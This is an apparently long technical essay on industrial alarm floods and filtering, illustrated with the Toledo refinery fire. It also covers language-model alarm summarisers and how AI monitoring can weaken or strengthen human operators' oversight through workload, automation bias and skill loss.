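An on-delay works very well against false alarms that are independent. If each reading has a probability p of passing the limit by chance, and the alarm needs n such readings in a row, the probability of a false alarm falls from p to pⁿ. The water company's monitor, which scores 500 signals once a minute with p = 0.1%, produced 720 false alerts a day. Requiring two high scores in a row would reduce that to fewer than one a day, and requiring three would reduce it to about one every four years.

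However, the delay also makes the monitor slower to report real faults. With n = 3, the alarm can sound up to three sampling intervals after the fault begins, which is three minutes here. Weak faults take longer to detect. If a small leak pushes the score over the threshold in only half of the readings, at random, a monitor that needs one high score takes two readings on average to detect it, while one that needs three in a row takes 14.

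Many false alarms are also correlated, because a drifting sensor or a forgotten bypass valve keeps producing high scores. Suppose the 720 high scores come in 36 runs that last 20 minutes on average, so that each run has a 95% chance of continuing at the next reading. About 90% of the runs (0.95²) last at least three readings, so the delay cuts the daily false alerts only from 36 to about 32. The company would need a delay of more than an hour to cut them to one a day.

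*InletScope* (2026), a study of a learned monitor for high-speed engine inlets, also found that requiring three outputs in a row removed brief alarms but not sustained ones. Fixing the sensor or the model is the better remedy for sustained false alarms.

Delays also use up time that the operator needs. For the tank that fills at 2% a minute, a three-minute delay would lower the highest workable limit from 80% to 74%. The tank normally fills to 75%, so the alarm would sound every night.

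### Shelving

Shelving lets operators silence an alarm they already know about. The alarm leaves the active list and returns automatically after a set period. This is useful when a technician is repairing a faulty sensor, but during an upset the operator may shelve an alarm about a problem that is getting worse.

This happened at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo. According to the CSB's timeline, two high-level alarms sounded at 17.53 for the tower that was filling with naphtha, one from the level controller and one from an independent transmitter. An operator shelved both at 18.06. Three minutes later, naphtha began flowing from the tower into the fuel gas mix drum, where it caused the fatal release.

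The operator presumably knew that the level was high, and CSB does not list the shelving as a cause. But the tower's two level alarms could have helped when the drum's own alarm sounded at 18.10 and the operators needed to work out where the liquid was coming from. By then, shelving had removed both alarms from the active list for everyone, not just for the operator who had shelved them.

The refinery allowed operators to shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours. A 10-minute limit would have restored the two level alarms at 18.16, about when an operator radioed colleagues to check the drum. It might be better to restore shelved alarms whenever a new alarm sounds on the same equipment. The tower's high differential pressure alarm sounded at 18.14, so this rule would have restored the level alarms two minutes earlier.

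### Rules that depend on the state of the plant

Engineers can also write rules that suppress alarms automatically. In the electrical fault described earlier, 11 alarms sounded across the town's water system. Three kinds of rule would shorten the list:

- State-based alarming changes an alarm's limit, priority or suppression according to what the equipment is doing. A stopped pump has no flow, so the system can suppress the alarms for low flow and low outlet pressure at the main pump and the booster station. That leaves seven.
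- Logical suppression uses one alarm to suppress another. The booster station shut down because of low inlet pressure, so its shutdown alarm makes the inlet-pressure alarm redundant. That leaves six.
- Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. The low tank and the low pressure in two districts can become "hill supply low", which leaves four.

The operator now sees that the main pump has failed, the standby has failed to start, the booster has shut down and the hill is losing supply. None of these alarms identifies the electrical fault, but two pumps failing together at one station suggests a shared cause.

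These rules fail if the control system is wrong about the state of the equipment. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, so a rule based on that reading could have suppressed the wrong alarms. To confirm that a pump has stopped, a rule should use two independent signals, such as the motor's current and the position of its switch.

A rule can also hide a second fault. If a main bursts just after the pump stops, the burst also lowers the outlet pressure, but the rule still suppresses the low-pressure alarm. Grouping has a similar weakness. A third district could lose pressure while "hill supply low" is already active, so the group alarm should sound again when another alarm joins the group.

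Flood suppression applies such rules to a whole set of alarms after a major event. When a compressor trips, for example, the control system suppresses a list of alarms that engineers expect the trip to cause. The alarm policy that the Toledo refinery issued after the fire allows this only when the alarms are no longer useful to the operator and suppressing them cannot create a hazard. Engineers also have to decide when the suppression ends, since an alarm that is irrelevant just after a trip may matter when staff restart the compressor an hour later.

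This works best when a flood has a clear trigger. On the evening of the Toledo fire, the crude unit was unstable but still running for much of the flood, so a rule triggered by its shutdown would not have helped.

### Could fewer repeats have ended the Toledo flood?

CSB concludes that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha into the drum. CSB's data allow a rough test of this conclusion. Between 17.30 and 18.45, the console received 765 alarms from 203 tags (the control system's names for individual measurements and devices), and six of those tags accounted for 47.2% of the alarms.

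| Alarms shown to the operators | Total in 75 minutes | Average in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 765 | 102 |
| All except those from the six most frequent tags | 404 | 54 |
| One alarm from each tag | 203 | 27 |

Removing the six most frequent tags would have left an average of about 54 alarms in 10 minutes, more than five times the usual threshold for a flood. Removing repeats could not have ended the flood either, because there would still have been 27 alarms if every tag had sounded only once.

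Still, cutting the load from 102 alarms to 27 would have helped considerably. At the 26 seconds per alarm that Buddaraju measured, one person would need almost 12 minutes to handle 27 alarms. At least two operators were at the controls that evening, so together they could have kept up and had some time left for the tower. CSB's conclusion is therefore plausible, but it depends on the operators using that time to find the source of the liquid.

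The most frequent alarm, for high flow into the drum, pointed to the source of the liquid, so a filter that suppressed the most frequent alarms would have removed one that operators needed. A one-minute off-delay would have reduced the burst of 22 alarms at 18.30 to a single line, which an operator might have read.

### Matching a flood to past floods

Suppression rules cover only the events that engineers have foreseen. Machine learning can instead search the alarm log for similar floods and show the operator what caused them. A simple way is to compare which alarms sounded:

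similarity = alarms in both floods ÷ alarms in either flood

If the 11 alarms in the water system include nine of the 10 from an earlier power failure, the two sets share nine of 12 distinct alarms, a similarity of 75%. The order and duration of alarms can also help, but both vary, and the same fault may set off different alarms the next time it happens.

In *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, Manca and Fay (2024) tested a method that uses the on-off pattern of every alarm over time. The Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, produced 310 alarm sequences, which they sorted into 14 classes. They compared their method with random guessing, always choosing the most common class, and four published methods.

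When given complete alarm sequences, the new method identified every sequence from a known class in the median test, while a method based only on which alarms had sounded identified 92%. But an operator can't wait for the complete sequence. After 10 minutes, the four leading methods were right only 63% to 66% of the time, and they took one to two hours to reach their best results.

New kinds of flood are harder to recognise. When the researchers left out each class in turn, none of the methods always recognised the missing class as new. At its best setting, the new method averaged 94.7% across identifying known classes and recognising new ones. A company would have to choose a setting without knowing the correct answers, so it would probably get somewhat worse results. The simulated alarm system also had no chattering alarms, which many real plants have, and no operators took part.

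A useful display would show the two or three closest past floods, the alarms that do not fit each one, and a "no good match" option. A single confident answer could mislead operators, as the wrong leak location did at San Pedro Bay.

### Finding and ranking causes

Other methods try to identify which alarm came from the original fault. Zhang, Hu and Gopaluni (2025), in *Discovering Alarm Event Causality Based on Neural Point Process Modeling*, trained a neural network to predict how often each alarm will sound. If the history of alarm A changes the prediction for alarm B, the method treats A as a possible cause of B. It then ranks alarms higher if they have few possible causes and many possible effects.

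The researchers simulated one fault in a pair of water tanks with five alarms and one in a chemical plant with 13. The method ranked the correct alarm first both times. Without information about how the chemical plant's equipment was connected, the method drew false links between unconnected parts but still ranked the same alarm first. Two faults are too few to estimate an error rate, and these tests also didn't involve operators.

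Real alarm logs may contain little to learn from. *LMT* (2026), which looks for causes in text alarms from a factory machine, had only 97 alarms from a week of operation. Staff often stopped the machine after an alarm and fixed the problem, which cut the sequence of alarms short.

Simple rules can also do better than complex methods. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, simulated floods in telecom networks, where they knew the exact cause of every alarm:

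| Method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Device with the earliest critical alarm | 65.0% |
| Language model that could query the network map | 62.5% |
| Language model without queries | 60.0% |
| The researchers' own method based on timing | 57.5% |

On alarms from a real telecom network, the rule of treating the earliest alarm as the root cause was right 77.3% of the time. The gaps between the rule and the language models are small, and results from telecom networks may not apply to chemical plants. But a company buying a root-cause tool should ask how much better the tool is than this rule. The rule is less reliable on systems that record when an alarm reached the control room instead of when the fault occurred.

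Even a correct ranking of causes may put alarms in the wrong order for an operator. At Toledo, the high level in the fuel gas mix drum resulted from earlier problems, so a root-cause ranking could have put it near the bottom, but it was the alarm closest to where people died. The display should show both the likely origin and the most urgent consequence.

A tool should also show which alarms its explanation does not cover. *MATERO-RCA* (2026) includes a step that adds the fewest extra candidate causes needed to account for every alarm, but its statistical guarantee applies only to the original causes. The unexplained alarms may be the most useful part of the result for an operator. If a power failure explains 11 of 12 alarms in the water system, the twelfth could be a second fault.

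### Language models as readers of alarms

Language models can turn a long alarm list into a short explanation. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system for cloud computing that first filters out unimportant alerts. More than a dozen critical alerts can remain, so a language model summarises them using company documents and past incident reports. The designers chose a faster model without extended reasoning because staff need the summary quickly.

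Products for industrial control rooms are also on sale. According to Emerson's product sheet *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026), the product's language model condenses alarm floods into prioritised summaries that highlight root causes, prepares nuisance alarms for engineers to review, and runs on the customer's hardware. *Al Lar Ma* (Kelly, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model application for power-grid alarms.

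The most thorough test so far also let the model act. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, connected general-purpose models to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant. When an alarm sounded, software sent the model a summary of the active alarms, the trends and the time left before each safety limit. The model chose one of 12 diagnoses and one action from an approved list, and a separate program checked the action. The model could be called at most once every 15 minutes.

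Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, ran 13 scenarios three times each. The plant's basic controls kept it within its safety limits in 24 of the 39 runs. The main model, Claude Sonnet 5 with high reasoning effort, and conventional advanced controls designed for the plant both did so in all 39. A simple table of rules also kept the plant within its limits in the 15 most dangerous runs, but it identified the fault in only two of them, while the model identified it in all 15. Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the run, which is easier than getting it right the first time.

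The errors matter for alarm triage too. Three of the 156 runs, which covered four model configurations, ended in an automatic shutdown. In one of the three, the model mistook a self-correcting disturbance for a serious fault and made it worse. That run was one of 42, out of the 60 that needed no action, in which the models acted anyway. They did no serious harm in the other 41.

The model's response depended heavily on what the summary included. In three runs, the plant received a new target for the composition of its product. The summary listed the target and the measured value but not the difference between them. The model did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference, the gap fell to 0.2 percentage points. A human operator who relies on a summary could overlook a problem in the same way.

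Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators or test them on a real plant. Language models can also generate false information with high confidence. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* calls this particularly dangerous in safety-critical systems. Each statement in a summary should therefore link to the alarms and readings it is based on, so the operator can check it.

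### Tests with people

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested alarm filtering on 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25. The participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, one of which caused an alarm flood. One group saw every alarm, and a second group had a filter that removed non-critical ones.

The filter made little difference when there were few alarms. During the alarm flood, the filtered group made fewer errors and kept the reactor from overheating for longer. The paper reports this as a longer "response time", which in that scenario means how long participants kept the plant under control. However, the filtered group's cooling adjustments were further from the values in the written procedure.

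The evidence is promising but weak. The researchers made 31 comparisons between the two groups, and at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. The difference in errors had a p-value of 0.034, so on its own it could be one of these. The test also did not measure whether the filter ever hid an alarm participants needed.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used the same kind of simulator to test AI advice on 47 people. About half saw a box with a suggested cause and control setting, and a button in the box blinked whenever the advice changed. Participants who strayed further from the advice tended to have worse outcomes. This may be because the advice was good, or because people already struggling were less able to follow it.

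Neither experiment shows how experienced operators would handle a filtered alarm flood in a real plant.

### The alarm that nobody sees

The main danger of filtering alarms is that operators usually don't find out when the filter hides a true one. They hear false alarms and can complain about them, so a company that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will tend to hide more and more alarms.

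An alarm was also hidden before the Toledo fire, though by a configuration error rather than a deliberate filter. At 18.30, a gas detector about six metres from the drum measured vapour above its alarm limit, which was 10% of the lowest concentration that can burn. The software that enforced the refinery's alarm settings wrongly kept this alarm disabled in the control room. The detector's reading reached 100% at 18.39, dropped, and then stayed at 100% from 18.43, three minutes before the vapour ignited.

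An alarm in the control room might not have changed the outcome, because a horn sounded outside and people could hear it in the background of radio calls. The control room display still showed the detector's reading, but an operator dealing with hundreds of alarms had little reason to look up a value that had not triggered one.

Leaving every alarm on the screen does not solve the problem either. At 102 alarms in 10 minutes, one operator would leave about 79 unanswered. Choosing carefully which 79 to hide might be safer than leaving to chance which ones go unanswered. However, suppressing an alarm may hide it from everyone, including a colleague who might otherwise have found it unread on the list.

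A filter is also most likely to fail in an unfamiliar upset, when operators need the alarms most, because it learns from common upsets or follows rules that engineers wrote for them. Even if 99.9% of the alarms it hid in ordinary floods were safe to hide, it could do much worse on the day of an accident.

### Keeping hidden alarms within reach

Companies can reduce this danger with a few rules:

- Some alarms should never be open to suppression. These include gas detectors, alarms that call for evacuation, and independent high-level alarms on vessels that can overflow. The list has to stay short. If it covered 5% of the 203 tags that sounded at Toledo, the operators would have had about 10 protected alarms.
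- The display should count what it hides, for example "31 hidden: 29 linked to power failure, 2 unexplained".
- Operators should be able to open the full list in time order with one click, and to turn the filter off.
- Shelved alarms should return after a short time, at a change of shift or when the condition gets worse.
- If the filter stops working, the system should tell the operator and show every alarm.

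The company also needs to compare its list of suppressed and disabled alarms with the approved list. At Toledo, the software that enforced the settings was wrong, so another program reading the same settings might have missed the error. A technician would have found it by applying test gas to the detector and checking the control room screen.

Engineers should regularly sample hidden alarms and decide whether the operator needed to see them. But a small sample can't rule out rare mistakes. If reviewers find no mistakes in N randomly chosen alarms, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

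3 ÷ N

To show that the filter wrongly hides fewer than one alarm in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 3,000 without finding a mistake. At 50 a week, that would take more than a year. They should therefore add a second sample, drawn from alarms that could have serious consequences and alarms that the filter hid shortly before an incident.

### Replaying past upsets

Engineers can test a filter by replaying past upsets, as they would with an AI monitor. For each upset, they should count the alarms that remain, list the alarms that mattered, and note whether and when the filter would have shown each one on the list. For Toledo, the list would include the tower's high level at 17.53, the drum's high level at 18.10, the flow into the drum, and the gas detector at 18.30. A filter that hid any of these would fail the test, even if it halved the number of alarms.

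The replay must give the filter only the information that was available at each moment. Besides keeping the replayed upset out of the training data, engineers can leave out every upset of the same type, as Manca and Fay did, to test whether the filter identifies the upset as a new type. They can also insert a second, unrelated fault into an old recording and check that its alarms still appear.

A replay has limits, though, because old logs don't contain alarms the company had disabled. Good results on a simulator are not enough either. Blakely found that detectors performed much worse on data from a real test loop, and the same could happen with alarm filters.

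The next step is a trial in the working control room, with the filter running in the background while operators keep the full alarm list. After each upset, engineers compare the filtered list with the full one. If the plant has one flood a month, a three-month trial covers only three floods, so operators should also practise with the filter on a training simulator. In some exercises, the filter should hide an important alarm, so that the company can see whether operators notice the count of hidden alarms, open the full list and find the fault in time.

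## When AI monitoring weakens human oversight

An AI monitor weakens human oversight when the same crew, facing the same events, is less likely to take the right action in time with the monitor than without it. This can make a plant less safe even if the monitor detects most faults.

A fair comparison of oversight with and without a monitor includes the events the monitor misses, because operators may check fewer readings themselves once they have one. It also measures what operators do rather than what the monitor detects. At the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, an alarm correctly indicated a high level in the fuel gas mix drum, but the people who responded drained flammable naphtha onto the ground. If a company cuts staff when it installs a monitor, it should compare the smaller crew with the monitor to the full crew without it.

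Counting events can mislead if some are much worse than others. Suppose a plant has 95 minor events and five serious ones, and the crew alone handles 80% of each kind. With a monitor, the crew handles 90% of the minor events but only 40% of the serious ones. The share of all events handled rises from 80% to 87.5%. But if a minor event does one unit of damage and a serious one does 100, the damage from unhandled events rises from 119 units to about 310.

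### A crew with and without a monitor

Suppose that a crew handles 80% of events without a monitor. The company installs one that detects 90% of events. The crew takes the right action in time on 85% of the detected events. It handles only 30% of the events the monitor misses, because it no longer checks the readings as often. In total:

share handled = d × r + (1 − d) × m = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 79.5%

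where d is the share of events the monitor detects, r is the share of detected events the crew handles, and m is the share of missed events the crew handles. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the crew's response:

| Situation | Detected and handled | Missed by the monitor but handled | All events handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 80% |
| Crew handles 85% of detected events | 76.5% | 3% | 79.5% |
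| Crew handles 95% of detected events | 85.5% | 3% | 88.5% |
| False alarms cut this to 60% | 54% | 3% | 57% |
| Crew handles 85%, and 80% of missed events | 76.5% | 8% | 84.5% |

With this monitor, the crew has to handle about 85.6% of the detected events to do as well as before. Raising that share by 10 percentage points adds nine points to the share of all events handled. Getting the crew to check the plant as carefully as it used to adds only five points, because the monitor misses few events.

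A company also needs to know how the crew would have handled the missed events without the monitor, because people may find those events hard to spot too. If the crew would have handled only 30% of them anyway, it lost nothing by relying on the monitor for alerts. But to reach 80% overall without the monitor, the crew must have handled about 85.6% of the other events, so the alerts didn't help with those.

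### Testing the argument against monitors

The argument that monitors weaken oversight has four premises:

- Operators have limited attention.
- The monitor takes up some of that attention, or removes information that operators used.
- Operators adapt by discounting the monitor's alarms or trusting its silence.
- Nothing else makes up for the loss.

There is strong evidence that operators' attention is limited. Buddaraju's operators fell behind at the highest alarm rates, and people are also poor at watching a quiet plant. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm system has to watch for rare events, so limited attention is also a good reason to install a monitor.

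An AI monitor can add to operators' workload if the company keeps all the existing alarms. An AI alert that takes two minutes to handle saves time if it replaces ten ordinary alarms, but adds work if operators still have to handle those alarms too. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

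In a later study by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge took this to suggest that aids work best when workload is high. However, the result does not show that alerts needing diagnosis help during an upset, because, unlike an autopilot, they add to the operator's work.

The evidence on how operators adapt is mixed. False alarms make people less likely to act on the next alarm, but this effect is much weaker when they can check it quickly. A company can therefore reduce the effect by making alarms quick to check.

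The weakest premise is that nothing makes up for the loss, because a monitor can detect faults that nobody would have noticed. Suppose a water main starts to leak and the controller speeds up the pump to keep the pressure steady. The operator sees normal pressure until the pump reaches full speed, and then it suddenly drops. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure like this, and recommended that the automatic system also check for unusual changes. If the crew alone would have caught none of these leaks early, acting on even half of the alerts would be an improvement.

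A monitor can also give operators more time to diagnose a problem. At Texas City, a material balance could have revealed the problem with the level reading two hours before the explosion. Two hours is enough time for an operator to call colleagues, compare instruments and stop the feed.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a more general case for monitors. If a person identifies 80% of hazards and an AI system independently identifies 70%, both miss the same hazard only 6% of the time:

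share identified = 1 − (0.20 × 0.30) = 94%

This works only if their errors are weakly correlated. If the AI finds nothing the person would have missed, the share stays at 80%. The paper also predicts the largest benefit when the AI checks the person's work instead of replacing it.

For the crew in the example, the same calculation gives 98% with the monitor, but the crew handled only 79.5% of events. Most of the gap, 13.5 percentage points, comes from events that the monitor detected but the crew failed to handle. The other five points come from events the monitor missed and the crew would have caught if it had kept checking as before.

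### Trials of AI decision support

Researchers have tested AI advice mainly on students. In the formaldehyde plant experiment described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, participants with AI advice reacted faster, recovered from alarms sooner and had fewer alarms than those without it. They also kept their control settings closer to the written procedures and reported a lower workload.

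But the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. The group with AI advice also had lower situational awareness, meaning it understood less about what the plant was doing and was likely to do next. Eye tracking showed that this group looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. The advice may have spared participants the work that would have taught them what was happening.

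The paper's abstract reports the opposite, that awareness rose. An earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), also contradicts itself. Its results section reports better overall performance without AI, but its discussion reports better performance with it. The published version reports that the AI group performed better. With these inconsistencies and only 47 participants, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

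Abbas and colleagues didn't test bad advice, because they treated the AI's suggestions as optimal. Even so, they found that participants in the alarm flood had difficulty recovering the plant and following the suggestions precisely.

Experience may affect how people use AI advice, but the pattern is unclear. Participants with the least industry experience favoured the AI's suggestions, while those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures. However, participants who were more familiar with control rooms used the suggestions more. If beginners do rely more on the AI, that would be a concern, because they are the least able to recognise a mistake.

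Abbas and colleagues also describe an older experiment on nuclear plant procedures, in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with a decision aid. Such results show that a good aid can help with a defined task, but not what happens after years of use or when the aid is wrong.

Amazu and colleagues used a study design that companies could copy. Two groups tested the alarm filter, a third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus AI advice. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI. A company that introduces all three tools together can't tell which helped, and could credit the AI for an improvement that came from better procedures.

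### A test with working operators

A simulator trial tested the two kinds of help that an AI monitor might offer, but it involved no AI. According to Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021), 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled the loss of a refrigeration compressor. While doing so, they also had to notice that a valve they had tried to close was still open, although the display showed it as closed.

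Each operator went through four versions of the emergency in random order, with a different faulty valve each time. The alarm system produced either about 250 alarms or about five. In two of the four runs, software also moved the plant towards a safe state, which cut the operator's control actions from about 120 to about eight.

Both kinds of help reduced the workload operators reported, but only the automatic actions reduced the amount of gas the plant burned off. Cutting the number of alarms from 250 to five left that amount about the same. The researchers measured the gas from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so the shorter alarm list probably didn't help operators find it much sooner.

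Operators who feel less busy are therefore not necessarily better at finding a hidden fault. This suggests that an AI monitor may help more by taking over routine actions than by shortening the list of alarms. The result might differ in a real upset, since the operators knew in advance that a valve would fail and were probably looking for it.

Trials with operators and AI are harder to find. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a test for software that recommends actions when a power grid might lose a piece of equipment. They tried it with one pilot participant, but their measures are still useful: how long the operator takes to carry out a plan, how much the plan changes the grid, and how far equipment remains outside its limits. Together, these come close to measuring whether an operator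 takes the right action in time.

More recent work in the nuclear industry has focused on the display. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that researchers have paid little attention to how operators should receive an AI diagnosis. Their design lists several possible causes, with a confidence level and reasons for each. It also shows the time left before the reactor shuts down and any readings that may come from a faulty sensor. This should make the diagnosis easier to challenge, but the paper describes only the design and does not report a trial with operators.

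### When the AI is wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem that the system failed to flag or to act on incorrect advice.

Researchers at Ohio State University tested how AI predictions affected 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses as they judged whether patients would soon need urgent care. Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025) reports that the test used ten past patient cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, more accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When predictions were wrong, performance collapsed, according to the Labroots headline. The drop occurred even when the system also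 displayed data that did not support its prediction.

Average results can hide this problem. Suppose that operators make the right decision 60% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. The advice then improves their average if it is correct more than 57% of the time. But a monitor could easily be that accurate and still be wrong about the one unfamiliar fault that destroys the plant, cutting the operators' chance of making the right decision from 60% to 20%.

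*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The percentages appear to cover all trials, including those with correct advice, so the share of incorrect advice that people followed may be higher. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook problems when an AI system raises no alert, which matters more for a monitor.

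These experiments do not settle whether control room operators trust AI too much or too little. The same operator might do both, ignoring a monitor that has often been wrong and accepting a fluent explanation from a new one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines incorrect explanations written by a language model. The researchers assume that a convincing but wrong explanation would mislead operators, but acknowledge that they did not test this. They suggest even a study with about ten participants would help.

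### How operators lose skill

Bainbridge described a problem that gets worse as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks that are easy to specify and leave operators with the rest, including whatever goes wrong. Operators then get little practice at the easy tasks but must take over when the plant is hardest to control.

Operators who are out of practice first get worse at judging when and how much to adjust a process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. Someone out of practice may overshoot, correct too far and set the process swinging. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own adjustments.

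Operators' diagnostic skill fades without practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

An AI monitor does not necessarily affect both kinds of skill. If it only reports findings, the operator still practises controlling the plant. But if it also names the cause, the operator may stop working it out. A good monitor can even reduce practice by helping engineers correct disturbances early. Suppose an operator used to diagnose 50 disturbances a year, and engineers now correct 45 of them early because of the monitor's findings. The plant is safer in most weeks, but the operator practises on only five a year, and these are probably the ones that the monitor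 detects late or not at all.

A trial in the first few months will miss this loss of skill, because the operators still have the skills they learned without the monitor. None of the control room trials described here measured how quickly those skills fade when operators use an AI monitor. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises a similar concern about pathologists who examine bone marrow. If AI takes over the routine work, they see fewer ordinary samples and may become worse at recognising when the AI is wrong.

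Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. Similarly, operators working with an AI monitor can diagnose a recorded fault before they see the monitor's answer. They should also practise on unfamiliar faults and learn general ways of solving problems, since no set of instructions covers every failure. Bainbridge considered it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

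Training operators to work without the monitor costs more as the automation improves, because they get less practice on the job. A company that plans to recover the monitor's cost by cutting its training budget may leave operators unable to manage without it.

### How operators lose track of the plant

A skilled operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for the process. They used this time to work out what had changed, what would happen next and what they might have to do.

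An operator who relies on an AI monitor to watch a system may have to work out what is happening after an alert arrives. If homes on a hill will lose water ten minutes after the alert and the operator needs 15 minutes to understand the situation, the alert comes too late, even if starting a standby pump takes only a minute. Companies should therefore include the time operators need to understand the situation when they decide how early the monitor has to escalate.

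Operators also can't fully check the monitor. Bainbridge pointed out that companies install a computer because it can consider more information than a person can, and do it faster, but then ask a person to check that it is working correctly. An operator can't recalculate an anomaly score from hundreds of measurements while the plant is running, and can at most judge whether the score seems plausible.

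For this reason, Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions, it should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be technically better. The material balance for Texas City meets this standard because an operator can compare what has gone in with what has come out. An autoencoder's score does not meet it, although a short list of independent checks can partly compensate.

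But automation doesn't always reduce understanding. In a study that Bainbridge cites, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions around the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot may have given them time to think during the emergency by taking over the flying. A monitor that handles routine alarms during an upset could do the same for an operator, provided the operator knows which tasks it has taken over.

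### Responsible for an alert that nobody could handle

After an accident, investigators can easily find the one alert that mattered, but the operator may have had no way to distinguish it from the rest during the event. The water company's monitor with 500 separate scores produced about 5,300 alerts for each real event it detected. If one of those alerts correctly reported a burst main, the log would show that the operator received and acknowledged it, which could look like negligence to someone who saw only that entry.

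The electrical fault in the same water system produced 11 alarms and 30 AI alerts. At 26 seconds per alarm and two minutes per AI alert, one operator would need about 65 minutes to handle the alarms and alerts that arrived in about ten minutes. It would be unfair for the company to blame the operator for missing one of these alerts, because the company created the workload.

Bainbridge described the job of watching an automated plant as very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual control. Operators who expect to take over in an emergency have a good reason to practise manual control.

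*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, in the context of military uses, that human oversight stops being useful as a safety measure when a person treats an AI system's suggestion as a decision they can't effectively challenge. Besides the authority to reject the system's advice, the person needs knowledge of the field, training, support and an understanding of how oversight can fail.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies similar ideas to air traffic control. Controllers can accept an AI recommendation, override it or modify it, and the system logs what they do. Their judgment of the risk also depends on their workload, their confidence and how reliable the AI has recently been. A fair review after an incident should therefore reconstruct those conditions along with the operator's choice. For a control room, it should ask:

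- whether the operator could notice the alert among everything else on the screen
- whether the alert contained enough information to choose a response
- whether enough time remained to understand the plant and act
- whether the operator had the authority, equipment and training to carry out the response.

If the answer to any of these is no, the company should look for the failure in the design of the monitor, the staffing or the procedures. In the formaldehyde experiment's alarm-flood scenario, for instance, only a worker outside could repair the cooling system. Until that was done, the most the control room operator could do was keep the reactor from overheating, so it would have been unfair to judge the operator by whether the fault disappeared.

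Operators should still bear some responsibility, because they can be careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Operators who know they will have to explain a decision may check the evidence more carefully, but this can only help when they have time. When they have more alerts than they can check, the threat of blame may instead lead them to acknowledge every alert quickly so that the log looks complete.

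Designers can also have a reason to send too many alerts, which is to avoid blame. If a monitor sends no alert before an accident, people will blame its designer, but if the operator ignored an alert, they may blame the operator instead. Alerting the operator to everything therefore protects the designer, but it makes each alert harder for the operator to respond to. To prevent this, the company should make whoever approves an alert responsible for showing that an operator can handle it on a busy day.

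Abbas and colleagues suggest sending AI advice to a supervisor instead of adding to the operator's workload. Their software could also predict from the plant's records and the operator's actions when a participant would fail to manage the alarm flood, with a reported accuracy of 95.8%. If this worked with real operators, the company could send help in time. But operators might reasonably object to software that judges their performance, and a company that ignored such a prediction would share the blame for the result.

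### Conditions that decide the outcome

The effect of a monitor depends less on its overall accuracy than on how it fits with the crew's work:

| Condition | Oversight tends to weaken if | Oversight tends to strengthen if |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | AI alerts come on top of the existing alarms | The monitor replaces alarms or takes over routine actions |
| Type of fault | The crew already finds these faults | The crew could not have found them in time |
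| Errors | The monitor and the crew depend on the same sensors | The monitor uses independent measurements |
| Time | The alert leaves no time to understand the plant | The alert comes early enough to diagnose the problem |
| Skill | Operators accept the monitor's diagnosis without practising their own | Operators regularly diagnose faults without it |
| Authority | Operators can't realistically reject the advice | Operators can check, change or reject it |

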